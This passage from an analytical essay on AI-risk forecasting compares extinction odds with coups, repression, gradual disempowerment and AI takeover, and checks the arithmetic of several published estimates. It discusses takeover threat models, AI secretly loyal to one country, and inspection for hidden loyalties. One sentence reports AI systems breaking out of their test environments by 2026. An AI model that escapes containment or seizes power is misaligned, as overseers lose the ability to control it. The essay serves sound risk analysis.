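Davidson gives a more specific example in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, a rebroadcast of the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). In his scenario, China develops very powerful AI a few years after the United States, and Xi Jinping uses it to secure his control. The United States remains a democracy and doesn't intervene, and China stays a dictatorship indefinitely.

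Repression needs the least to get started of the three routes, because the ruler is already in place and the AI doesn't have to be superhuman to watch people more closely than the police can now. But a government that has automated only its surveillance still needs people to make arrests and fight wars, so some of the old checks on its power remain. Making the dictatorship last would take much more advanced AI, close to what Reeves has in the coup story. Repression may therefore be the most likely route to a dictatorship without being the most likely route to a permanent one.

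### What each outcome requires

The table compares these routes with a deliberate AI attack that kills everyone, using the conditions for extinction that Vermeer gave after RAND's study.

| Outcome | Who has to want it? | What must AI be able to do? | What could prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction through an AI attack | The AI, or someone directing it | Reach people everywhere, and keep running without them | Remote survivors, and the AI's own need for human workers |
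| A coup | A few people | Replace enough soldiers and officials, and stay loyal | Outside checks on AI companies and armies |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody | Do nearly all work more cheaply than people | Voters, owners and governments that act early |
| Lasting repression | A government in office | Watch the population and replace those who might refuse orders | Revolt, refusal or foreign rivals |

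Far more people want power than want humanity to die out. Rulers also benefit from having subjects, or at least from staying alive. This difference in motives supports the argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) that people using AI are far more likely than a rogue AI to cause any given harm, and would do so much sooner. They were responding to a public statement, signed by many AI industry leaders, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In their view, the history of technology shows that the greatest dangers come from people who use it to gain wealth and power.

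If people with AI could do anything a rogue AI could, they could cause extinction too, so the argument that a lasting loss of power is likelier depends on what people want. It is a good reason to doubt that misuse would cause extinction, but a weaker reason to doubt that misaligned AI would, since such an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of industrial growth.

Lazar and colleagues also made an argument about timing. They thought most people who signed the statement expected runaway AI to be some way off and to need an unpredictable scientific advance. By 2026, as Aaronson noted, AI systems were breaking out of their test environments. That weakens this argument but not the one about motives, which doesn't depend on timing.

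Making AI reliably obedient would reduce the danger of extinction from misaligned AI, but it might make a dictatorship easier, because coups and repression work best with AI that follows orders. Gradual disempowerment can also happen with obedient AI. Someone who is optimistic about alignment and pessimistic about politics therefore has good reason to give extinction low odds and concentration of power much higher odds.

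Attempts to prevent extinction could also concentrate power. Lazar and colleagues warned that the AI leaders who signed the statement were also the best placed to accumulate power, and that the regulations they proposed would strengthen their position. Some measures help against both dangers. Davidson and his co-authors recommend inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties, which might also uncover aims that no human gave the systems.

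The loss of power has many historical precedents. Armies have overthrown governments, elected leaders have dismantled democracies, and the rulers of oil states have governed without much need for their citizens' consent. Humanity has never gone extinct, although we could not have observed it if it had. But the precedents for losing power cover only the early steps of each route to a lasting loss, because nobody has ever ruled the whole world and no dictatorship has proved permanent.

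### An estimate from past cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff tried to estimate both kinds of risk from past cases. He collected several reference classes for superhuman AI, which are sets of similar events whose frequency can serve as a starting point for a forecast. He then estimated the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's resources that it would control.

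These are his weighted averages for a fifty-year period, in percent. A dash means that he didn't use the class for that estimate.

| Reference class | Extinction | Share controlled by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species much more intelligent than those before them | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005 | – |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9 | 13.7 |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07 | 30.5 |
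| Governments and companies | – | 20 |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3 | – |

Depending on how he combined the classes, his estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0.01 to about 17 percent, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. His estimates of AI's share of resources ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages from about 16 to 26 percent. He concluded that we should expect AI to control a much larger share of the world than the odds of extinction suggest. He placed existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, between the two ranges.

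The upper average for control, 26 percent after fifty years, looks like a mistake. It is a geometric mean, a kind of average that gives more influence to very small numbers. His geometric mean is 0.8 percent for AI's first ten years and 3.3 percent for all time. None of the classes it averages has a higher value after fifty years than for all time, so with the same weights the fifty-year mean can't be higher than 3.3 percent. Moving the decimal point one place would give 2.6 percent, which falls between the other two. The correction doesn't reverse his conclusion, because 2.6 percent is still well above the matching figure for extinction, 0.03 percent.

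A bigger problem is that the two columns measure different things. An average share of 16 percent could mean that AI has a 16 percent chance of controlling everything, or that it will certainly control 16 percent and people will keep the rest. Only the first involves much risk of disaster. By Freitas-Groff's measure, governments and companies already control about a fifth of the world's resources, and humanity hasn't lost control of its future to them. He also says that AI control, as he defines it, could increase human potential.

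The gap between the two columns disappears for intelligent species, the class to which he gives the most weight. He estimates that new species drove 6.7 percent of others to extinction and took 6 percent of the available resources. The gap in his overall figures therefore depends on the other classes, which he calls far less informative, such as the share of work that AI might automate.

The species figures also depend heavily on which species he counts. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. But he knew of no other great ape that had driven a species to extinction, so he also divided the half by the number of great ape species:

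50 / 8 ≈ 6 percent

Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives about 0.1 percent. We can't tell from the data whether AI is more like a human or an average primate.

His estimate from inventions is uncertain for another reason, which is that no invention has ever caused human extinction. He begins with a standard statistical assumption that works like having already seen half an extinction in one trial. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is:

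0.5 / (n + 1)

With 20 such inventions, that comes to about 2.4 percent. Another standard assumption, which treats every possible rate as equally likely at the start, gives 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. Changing only the starting assumption nearly doubles the answer.

Freitas-Groff called the work rough and non-academic, and encouraged people to adjust the numbers. He found arguments over which reference class is best useful for showing what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. People who worry most about extinction tend to compare humanity to the animals it displaced. Those who compare AI to earlier inventions or to large organisations will expect it to gain a lot of power but probably leave people alive.

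### Would the loss be permanent?

Unlike extinction, a loss of power can be undone, and often has been. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks whether we couldn't respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. A slow process gives people time to notice falling wages or unresponsive governments and vote for change while their votes still count.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. The early stages could look like success, with fast growth, less crime and better public services. By the time people objected, the companies that profited from AI would have more money to influence politicians and public opinion. Duvenaud expects candidates to promise human oversight at every election and fail to deliver it, because any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and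 how many major business decisions AI makes, which might give earlier warning. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Dictatorships have fallen because soldiers changed sides, officials stopped cooperating or the population revolted. If AI replaced all of these people, past failures would be a much weaker guide to how long a new dictatorship might last. Those who fear permanent dictatorship therefore use history to show that people seize power, but reject it as a guide to how long they keep it. That may be reasonable, since AI changes how long people can keep power more than whether they seize it. But it means they have no evidence from past regimes that any dictatorship could last forever, and must rely on an argument about how one would work.

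A dictator with an AI army would also still have problems. He might die without an agreed successor, lose a war, or find that his AI no longer obeyed him. Suppose all such dangers together gave his regime a 1 percent chance of ending each year. It would last a century with a probability of:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

A regime with a 1 percent risk of collapse each year would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07 percent and keep it there. AI might make that possible, but claiming that a regime would be permanent is far stronger than claiming that it would outlast every dictatorship so far. A century of worldwide tyranny might also do damage that later generations couldn't repair, even if the regime eventually fell.

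While several powerful states exist, a dictator in one of them can't easily rule the world, and people elsewhere remain free. But competition between these states also pushes each one to automate its army and economy, which makes gradual disempowerment more likely. Davidson thinks one country could get so far ahead that it has no serious rivals. It might then conquer other countries, or sell them AI that was secretly loyal to it. Even if that didn't happen, and the Chinese dictatorship in his example lasted indefinitely beside a free United States, he would call that a permanent loss for the world. It would be unclear whether this met Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, since most of humanity might still flourish.

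AI could make good governments last longer too. Davidson thinks that democracies with well-aligned AI could become much more secure against coups, because AI would not sacrifice democracy for other goals, as politicians sometimes do. If he is right, the danger is greatest before these safeguards exist, and we shouldn't assume that every later generation faces the same risk.

AI progress might also stall before it caused a lasting loss of power. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Yet those accounts also predict mass unemployment, political conflict and competition for energy, any of which could delay the data centres and chip factories that further progress depends on. An interruption might give people time to recover their influence, or it might come as a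 war that makes things worse.

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and food to stay alive. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, humans are unlikely to survive it for long. Duvenaud imagines a long and comfortable period first, in which families live in luxury apartments while the machine economy doubles repeatedly, until some basic resource runs short. Others may then see it as selfish to use an acre of land for a few humans when the same energy could run millions of digital minds.

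Someone who accepts this account could think extinction by 2050 is very unlikely and disempowerment is likely, yet expect most futures in which humans are disempowered to end in extinction eventually. The large gap between the two probabilities would come from the 2050 cutoff. A human dictatorship is different in this respect, because at least the ruler wants some humans to survive.

### Could losing control be good?

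Davidson argues that handing control to AI would not always be a disaster. He says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI with our values might handle many problems better than we do. It could also give people more real control, as a good doctor gives a patient more control over an illness. He thinks refusing to hand control to such an AI could be a grave mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues would consider losing control an enormous loss even if people lived comfortably. If most of the economy went into calculations that meant nothing to people, humanity could no longer use those resources for its own ends. This objection is convincing when the economy has drifted away from human purposes, but less so in Davidson's case, where the AI is pursuing those purposes.

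In his interview with Duvenaud, Wiblin suggested that a future run by AI might be good even if no human had approved of it, which is similar to Greaves's point about flourishing successors. Duvenaud answered that we don't have to settle this now. If people keep control and continue to flourish, they can still decide later to create such a future. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if humanity lost power by accident and got the future it would have chosen.

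His answer is a good reason to avoid irreversible handovers. But keeping the decision open is risky if human governments are likely to start wars or become dictatorships in the meantime. The question also affects the probabilities people report. Two people might both give a 60 percent chance that AI will make nearly all important decisions by 2100. If one of them expects half of those futures to be good, her p(doom) from this source is only 30 percent, while the other's could be as high as 60 percent.

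### Few people have put numbers on these routes

Apart from surveys, such as a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, there are few published estimates for the separate routes, and those few cover very different events.

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, July 2025 | An AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | About 10 percent |
| Davidson, July 2025 | The same risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI | About 2 percent |
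| Metaculus, October 2025 | The United States is not a democracy by 2030 | 25 percent |
| Duvenaud, August 2025 | The destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 | 70 to 80 percent |

Davidson's 10 percent comes closest to an estimate for a single route. He based it on how fast AI was improving, how little interest the American government showed in regulating AI companies, and how poorly American institutions were restraining the president. When the interviewer asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no number.

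A coup in one country is not yet a permanent loss of power for humanity. If, for illustration, one such coup in five led to lasting control over the whole world, his figure would imply a risk of:

0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent

That probability is no higher than some people's estimates for extinction. Coups in other countries and in later decades would add to it, as would the other two routes, but it depends heavily on whether the new regime lasts and spreads.

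The Metaculus forecast comes from a collection titled *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*. It isn't about AI, and it seems to conflict with Davidson's estimate of 2 percent for the political risk without AI, which covers a much longer period. The two probably differ because a country can stop qualifying as a democracy without a coup. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave only a 3 percent chance that Donald Trump would hold power beyond 2028, so at least 22 of their 25 percentage points must come from other outcomes. Much of that could be democratic decline that a later election reverses.

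Duvenaud's number is by far the highest, but it covers more than gradual disempowerment. He told Wiblin that in the most likely future, people gradually lose some of their influence and then lose the rest through a failure of alignment or some faster takeover. Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment. He guesses that the cases he has in mind are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Part of this disagreement may be about labels, since Duvenaud's most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment and ends in a catastrophe that Davidson would probably attribute to misalignment.

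## When is a low extinction figure consistent with a high figure for other bad outcomes?

The laws of probability rule out very few combinations of a low extinction figure and a high figure for other bad outcomes. Someone can put extinction at 2 percent and existential catastrophe at 30 or even 90 percent without contradiction, because existential catastrophe includes extinction. But every such combination commits a person to other beliefs, such as how often an AI that seized power would let people live, and those beliefs can be much harder to defend than the numbers. Christiano's estimates from April 2023 are the most explicit published example.

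### Christiano's breakdown

In a podcast interview late that month, Christiano said the chance of doom might be as high as 50-50 shortly after AI reaches human level. He also gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead. Fortune (2023) reported the two figures side by side. After seeing some people misinterpret his podcast numbers, Christiano wrote out a longer list, in percent:

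| Outcome | How he divides it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 15 by AI systems that humans build, 7 by smarter systems that those AI systems build later | 22 |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11 because of a takeover, 9 for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 20 |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 22 through takeover, 9 through deaths without a takeover, 15 in some other way | 46 |

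He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. The 15 percent in the last row covers futures such as a permanent dystopia or one in which people make unwise commitments they can't take back.

The last row leaves out the 11 percent because those deaths happen in takeovers, which are already included in the 22 percent. Of the 46 percent chance of a ruined future, 20 percentage points are for futures in which most people die, which leaves 26 for those in which most people are still alive after ten years. One reader, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80 to 90 percent, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20 than to 50. After reading the list, the reader decided that the two of them disagreed less than it had seemed.

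Christiano gave no figure for literal extinction. He told a reader that by "most humans" he meant more than half, so one of these disasters could leave billions of people alive. Yet in the last row he relabelled the 9 percent chance of most humans dying without a takeover as extinction. He admitted that this was imprecise, and said he thought the probabilities of extinction and of most humans dying were fairly close but wasn't sure. If they aren't close, 46 percent is probably too high, since humanity might recover from a war that killed 60 percent of people.

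Christiano also said that 20 percent was fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die on average. If nobody died in the other 80 percent of futures, everyone would have to die in the first 20 percent for the two figures to match exactly. If the disasters killed three-quarters of people on average, the other futures would need average losses of about 6 percent. So he may have expected most of these disasters to kill nearly everyone, but his numbers are also consistent with less deadly ones.

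It's also tempting to divide 11 by 22 and conclude that he gave a takeover a 50 percent chance of killing most people. A reader pointed out that the 11 percent covers only the ten years after powerful AI, while the line for takeover has no such limit. If takeovers killed most people later in another 3 percent of futures, the answer would be:

(11 + 3) / 22 ≈ 64 percent

Fifty percent is therefore a minimum. Christiano said that almost all of his takeover risk falls within the ten years anyway, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. But that only covers when takeovers happen, and an AI that took power in the fifth year could still kill people decades later.

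Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might give a probability as 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 percent for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. These swings are about as large as the gap between his 20 percent for most people dying and his 46 percent for a ruined future. But the probability of a ruined future can't be lower than the probability of most people dying, because he counts every future in which most people die as ruined.

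Another commenter reached similar numbers by a different route. The commenter set aside 33 percent for futures that fit no category. The stated odds were 10 percent for an existential catastrophe through misuse and, leaving misuse aside, 60 to 40 that people solve alignment before AI can take over. Applying them to the remaining 67 percent reproduces the commenter's totals:

- Takeover: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 24 percent
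- Misuse: 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 7 percent
- A good outcome: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 36 percent

The commenter's 24 percent for takeover and 7 percent for misuse add up to 31 percent for doom. The commenter thought many people would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, so they put the chance of everyone dying at 15 to 20 percent. Adding half of the takeover figure to the misuse figure gives 19 percent, but this assumes that everyone dies in the other half of the takeovers and in every misuse catastrophe. The uncategorised 33 percent could also include extinctions. The commenter didn't see the match with Christiano's estimates as confirmation, and guessed that it mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

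They did disagree about disasters without a takeover. The commenter thought the world was so robust that it would take active effort to push it off course. Christiano replied that it was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, which have "no outer feedback loop" to keep things on course. This is a reason to expect extinction to be less likely than other bad outcomes, since people usually fight a threat to their lives when they see one, but a society can drift into a bad political order without anything forcing it back.

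### What a takeover figure implies about extinction

Suppose someone accepts Christiano's 22 percent for takeover but puts extinction at only 2 percent. Even if every extinction came through a takeover, the chance of extinction given a takeover could be no higher than:

2 / 22 ≈ 9 percent

The person must believe that an AI with effectively all power would leave some humans alive at least ten times out of eleven. If half of the extinction risk came from engineered pathogens rather than takeover, the highest chance of extinction they could assign to a takeover would fall to about 4.5 percent. Even Greenblatt expects extinction in about 25 percent of takeovers. Anyone who agrees with him and with Christiano's 22 percent chance of takeover should put extinction at 5.5 percent or more.

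The same calculation also works backwards. For someone who is sure about the 2 percent, it limits how likely a takeover can be:

| Chance of extinction given takeover | Highest possible chance of takeover |
| --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 40 percent |
| 9 percent | 22 percent |
| 25 percent | 8 percent |
| 50 percent | 4 percent |
| 90 percent | 2 percent |

A reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was about 95 percent confident that superintelligence would take over if it came soon, but put the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at only 10 to 30 percent. The reader strongly disagrees with the book about extinction, yet multiplying these figures still gives an extinction risk of about 10 to 29 percent if superintelligence comes soon. When the takeover figure is this high, the extinction figure can be very low only if a takeover is very unlikely to kill everyone.

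A low extinction figure doesn't limit the chance of a dystopia run by humans, since the rulers would want to stay alive. An extinction risk of 2 percent is then as consistent with a 60 percent chance of dictatorship as with a 6 percent chance.

The dictator might lose control of his AI, however. Suppose dictatorship has a 40 percent chance, one dictator in ten loses power to his own AI systems, and Greenblatt's 25 percent applies after that. This route alone adds:

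0.40 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1 percent

That is half of the 2 percent. The person can still hold both numbers, but only if they are fairly confident that dictators will keep control.

Gradual disempowerment may or may not amount to an AI takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) counts it as one if people voluntarily hand over decisions to AI to save money or keep up with competitors. The two economists expect the result to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's. If someone gives such a takeover a 40 percent chance and extinction a 2 percent chance, the chance that AI control leads to extinction can be at most 5 percent. If people hand over most decisions but a few owners can still overrule the AI, the case is closer to a dictatorship and the 5 percent limit matters less.

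A low extinction figure can also come from thinking only about sudden disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki separate existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that occur without one:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

If such a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and humanity avoids any permanent loss in four cases out of five, catastrophes contribute 2 percent to the total risk of permanent loss. A 20 percent chance of gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe raises the total to 22 percent. Someone who asks only whether humanity would recover from a catastrophe leaves out this second risk. Two people who agree completely about wars, pandemics and cyberattacks can therefore report totals of 2 and 22 percent.

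### How long each probability covers

People in a permanent dystopia would still face wars, diseases and the effects of their rulers' later decisions, so some of those futures could end in extinction after a forecast's end date, such as 2100.

For example, suppose someone gives extinction a 2 percent chance this century and permanent dystopia a 30 percent chance. The numbers are invented, as is the 1 percent risk of extinction per decade for anyone living in the dystopia. Over 300 years, the chance that such a society dies out is:

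1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent

Multiplying by the 30 percent chance of dystopia adds about 8 percentage points to the extinction figure, raising it from 2 to about 10 percent. Over a thousand years, it would add about 19 points. The total of 32 percent for existential catastrophe stays the same in both cases, because the extra extinctions happen in futures the person had already counted as dystopian.

Given enough time, all 30 points would end in extinction. Growiec and Prettner note that if humanity faces even a small risk of extinction that never falls, eventual extinction is certain. The expected time until extinction is one divided by the yearly risk, or roughly a thousand years in this example. The same is true of good futures, so under a constant risk, everyone's extinction figure would be 100 percent if the figure had no end date.

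The result is different if the risk falls fast enough. Growiec and Prettner calculate the chance of surviving from the risk added up over time, which can stay finite even over infinite time. If the risk were 1 percent per decade in the first century and halved every century after that, people in the dystopia would have about an 18 percent chance of ever dying out. That would add 5.5 percentage points to the extinction figure instead of 30. So someone who expects extinction to remain much less likely than dystopia forever, and not only until 2100, has to expect the extinction risk within the dystopia to become very low.

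Some bad futures may also be temporary. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* objects to counting even a very long tyranny as an irreversible loss. The commenter imagines that humanity has a 10 percent chance of a utopia that lasts until the stars go cold and a 90 percent chance of a thousand years of tyranny, after which the same odds apply again. Humanity would almost certainly reach utopia eventually. On this view, a forecaster could give tyranny a 90 percent chance and existential catastrophe almost none.

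The argument works only if people survive long enough to keep rolling. With the same invented risk of 1 percent per decade, humanity would survive a thousand-year tyranny with a probability of about 37 percent. If U is the chance of ever reaching utopia, then:

U = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37 × U

This makes U about 15 percent, and humanity dies out in the other 85 percent of cases. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, U would be about 92 percent. Whether a tyranny that would one day have fallen counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on the risk of extinction. The commenter considers this tyranny far less likely than an oligarchy that AI keeps stable, which might never end.

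### Beliefs that both figures share

AI can't cause human extinction or a permanent dictatorship until it is powerful enough. If new evidence makes AI that powerful more likely, the probabilities of both outcomes should normally rise. A person who raises only one has also changed their mind about something else.

Growiec and Prettner describe this with a decision tree. Transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within some period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. If it takes over, it is misaligned with probability p₃. Even an AI that starts out aligned might be unable to correct its goals later, with probability p₄. It might, for instance, keep using an industrial process after people discover that the pollution is deadly. Adding the two routes gives:

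p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the first route has a 12.5 percent chance and the second about 6 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. Both routes begin with p₁p₂, so if transformative AI became certain, both chances would double and the total would rise to 37.5 percent.

Growiec and Prettner often describe both routes as leading to extinction, but they count permanent disempowerment as doom too. If one in ten of these dooms is literal extinction, the extinction figure rises from about 2 percent to nearly 4, and the figure for disempowerment with survivors rises from about 17 percent to 34. Doubling the larger figure while leaving extinction at 2 percent would mean assuming that a takeover had become half as likely to end in extinction. That assumption could be reasonable if, say, tests had shown that AI systems care about people, but better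 AI alone wouldn't justify it.

Two people with the same p(doom) might also react differently to the same news. Growiec and Prettner reach a total of about 20 percent with another set of made-up numbers, in which transformative AI is certain and takeover has a 30 percent chance. Someone with this view wouldn't change either figure if they learned that transformative AI was about to arrive, while the person who assigned 50 percent to every step would have to double both. The economists made up the numbers because they knew of no expert estimates for the separate steps.

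Christiano's list can show how a change in one estimate should affect the others. He suggested in the comments that someone confident that takeover was a real problem and hard to fix could reasonably double the list's takeover probabilities. The chance of takeover would then rise from 22 to 44 percent. If everything else kept its proportions, the chance of other ruined futures would fall from 24 to about 17 percent, because fewer futures would be free of takeover. The total chance of a ruined future would rise from 46 to about 61 percent, and the chance that most people die within ten years would rise from 20 to about 28 percent. The gap between those two figures would widen a little, but someone who doubled the takeover risk could keep the chance of most people dying at 20 percent only by also deciding that takeovers were less deadly.

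Both estimates also depend on how hard people try to prevent a disaster. Christiano assumed in his list that they would do their best. He thought that with no effort, the chance of takeover by human-built AI would be more like 50 percent than 15, though he found it hard to say what "no effort" would mean. A dystopia estimate that assumes governments do nothing shouldn't be compared with an extinction estimate that assumes they respond well.

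Some beliefs do push the two figures apart:

| If this becomes more likely | Extinction | Lasting bad futures with survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI arrives | Rises | Rise |
| AI reliably obeys its owners | Falls | Takeovers become rarer, but dictatorships may become more common |
| An AI that takes over cares slightly about people | Falls | Rise |
| People prevent takeovers | Falls | Fall, unless preventing them concentrates power |

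The third row can look suspicious because the probability taken from extinction is moved to another disaster, so the total stays high. *Varieties of Doom* criticises debates about p(doom) for something similar. It argues that people treat several different outcomes as one to make agreement look deeper than it is. It also describes the outcomes as interlocking layers, so someone who stops believing in one moves their anxiety to the layer before it.

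When someone lowers their extinction figure, whether they should raise their figure for other bad outcomes depends on the argument that changed their mind. If RAND convinces them that a hostile AI would struggle to kill every human, some of their extinction probability should move to takeovers that leave survivors, since the RAND team didn't ask whether AI would try to take power. If they instead become convinced that AI won't develop aims of its own, they should also lower their probability of takeover, and most of that probability should move to futures without a takeover. If their total for all bad outcomes stays the same whichever argument they accept, they probably chose the total before considering the arguments.

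### Splitting a danger into parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found that people give an event a higher total probability when a question divides it into named parts. In one of their experiments, participants put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73 percent. The two figures should have been equal, because both covered all deaths from natural causes.

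Tversky and Koehler explained this with what they called support theory. On this account, people judge an event by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which the theory calls its support. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is:

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Naming the parts of a broad outcome reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid, so their support for that outcome grows. Suppose someone's support for "a lasting disaster with survivors" is 20 and their support for everything else is 80, which gives the disaster a 20 percent chance. If they then consider dictatorship, takeover with survivors and gradual disempowerment separately, their support for the three might be 12, 10 and 8. The total is now 30 against 80, which gives the disaster a chance of about 27 percent, though they have learned nothing new about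 the world.

Listing the other bad outcomes in more detail than extinction could exaggerate the gap between their estimated odds. "Everyone dies" sounds like a single event, while lasting disasters with survivors are listed under many names. Extinction could also happen in several ways, such as through engineered pathogens, industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, or an AI that aims to kill people. Someone who breaks down one outcome should break down the other in similar detail.

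Listing the parts of a category separately can make people's estimates of the total more or less accurate. About 92 percent of deaths were natural, and in the experiment, listing the natural causes brought estimates closer to that figure. Unnatural deaths made up about 8 percent, but participants' average estimate rose from 32 percent for the whole category to 53 percent for accidents, homicide and other causes listed separately. For futures that have no track record, we can't check whether listing the outcomes makes estimates better or worse.

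People often estimate the odds of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of several conditions that must all hold, such as Vermeer's four conditions for an AI to wipe out humanity. This soon gives a small number, while adding up the probabilities of alternative outcomes soon gives a large one. Someone who estimates extinction by multiplying and dystopia by adding may find a wide gap that comes partly from the method.

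One blogger's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how much the links matter. The reviewer multiplied the chance that people build superintelligent agents (90 percent), that ordinary training fails to align them (30), that more sophisticated methods fail too (30), that nobody shuts the project down after a near miss (40), and that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80):

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 percent

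The two steps about alignment together have a 9 percent chance of failing. If the reviewer had treated them as one step and guessed 20 percent, the answer would have been 5.8 percent. The reviewer correctly made each probability conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, but it is easy to set these figures too low. If ordinary training failed to align an AI, that would suggest alignment was harder than expected, so other methods would be more likely to fail too. Some critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

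A person can test how they divide probability between extinction and other bad outcomes by estimating good futures in the same detail. Suppose someone puts extinction at 2 percent, several kinds of lasting disaster with survivors at 55 percent in total, and several kinds of good future at 65 percent in total. These add up to 122 percent, so at least some of the estimates must be too high. Scaling them all down in proportion would put extinction at about 1.6 percent and the other disasters at about 45 percent, a smaller but still very large gap.

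The effect in the experiment was also too small to produce most of the gaps that matter here. The largest increase, from 32 to 53 percent, was a factor of about 1.7, which could turn 18 percent into 30 but not 2 percent into 30. Longer lists might have a larger effect, but a tenfold or twentyfold difference needs some other explanation.

Christiano's estimates provide a rough check on whether naming the parts raises the total. On the podcast, he put doom as a whole at up to 50-50, and the parts he listed afterwards added up to 46 percent, so naming them apparently didn't raise his total. But he may have adjusted them to fit the figure he had just given, and a four-point difference means little when his answer can change by 16 points overnight.

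### Which splits hold up

A low chance of extinction is easiest to reconcile with a high chance of human dictatorship, because the two figures can differ by any amount. The weakest part of such a forecast is usually the claim that the dictatorship would be permanent.

A low chance of extinction with a high chance of AI takeover is harder to defend. Someone who puts extinction at 2 percent and takeover at 22 percent must be much more confident than Greenblatt that an AI would be willing to spare people. If they put extinction at 6 percent instead, they need to be only a little more confident than Greenblatt. Christiano's estimates avoid the problem because he puts the chance that most people die at 20 percent and never claimed that the chance of extinction was only a few percent.

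Gradual disempowerment fits well with a low risk of extinction over the next few decades. It may not fit with a low risk over the centuries after that, which an estimate of extinction risk by 2100 doesn't cover.

A low extinction figure and a high figure for other bad outcomes are most clearly inconsistent when they rest on different assumptions about AI progress. For example, someone might put extinction at 2 percent because they think powerful AI has only a 20 percent chance of arriving this century, but give permanent dictatorship through powerful AI a 40 percent chance over the same period. The dictatorship can't happen without the AI, so its probability can be at most 20 percent, even if every future with powerful AI ended that way.

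## Do surveys and forecasting tournaments show the same gap?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments only partly show the same gap. People asked about both extinction and a milder disaster usually give the milder one higher odds, but the size of the gap varies. Those who doubt that AI is very dangerous tend to put the milder disaster many times higher, while those who worry most about AI put the two fairly close together. Many of the best-known studies can't show how extinction compares with a dictatorship or a takeover, because they either count only deaths or combine extinction with disempowerment in one question.

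### A tournament that counted deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and superforecasters. The superforecasters had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. All participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and the institute gave prizes for good written reasoning.

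Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, summarised the AI results together with the institute. Participants gave the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median answers, in percent, were:

| Group | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
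| Superforecasters (88) | AI kills over 10 percent of people | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| Superforecasters (88) | Extinction from AI | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| AI experts (30) | AI kills over 10 percent of people | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| AI experts (29) | Extinction from AI | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |

Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at almost six times the chance of extinction from AI, and experts put it at four times. These ratios suggest that superforecasters expect about 18 percent of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts about 25 percent. The percentages are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

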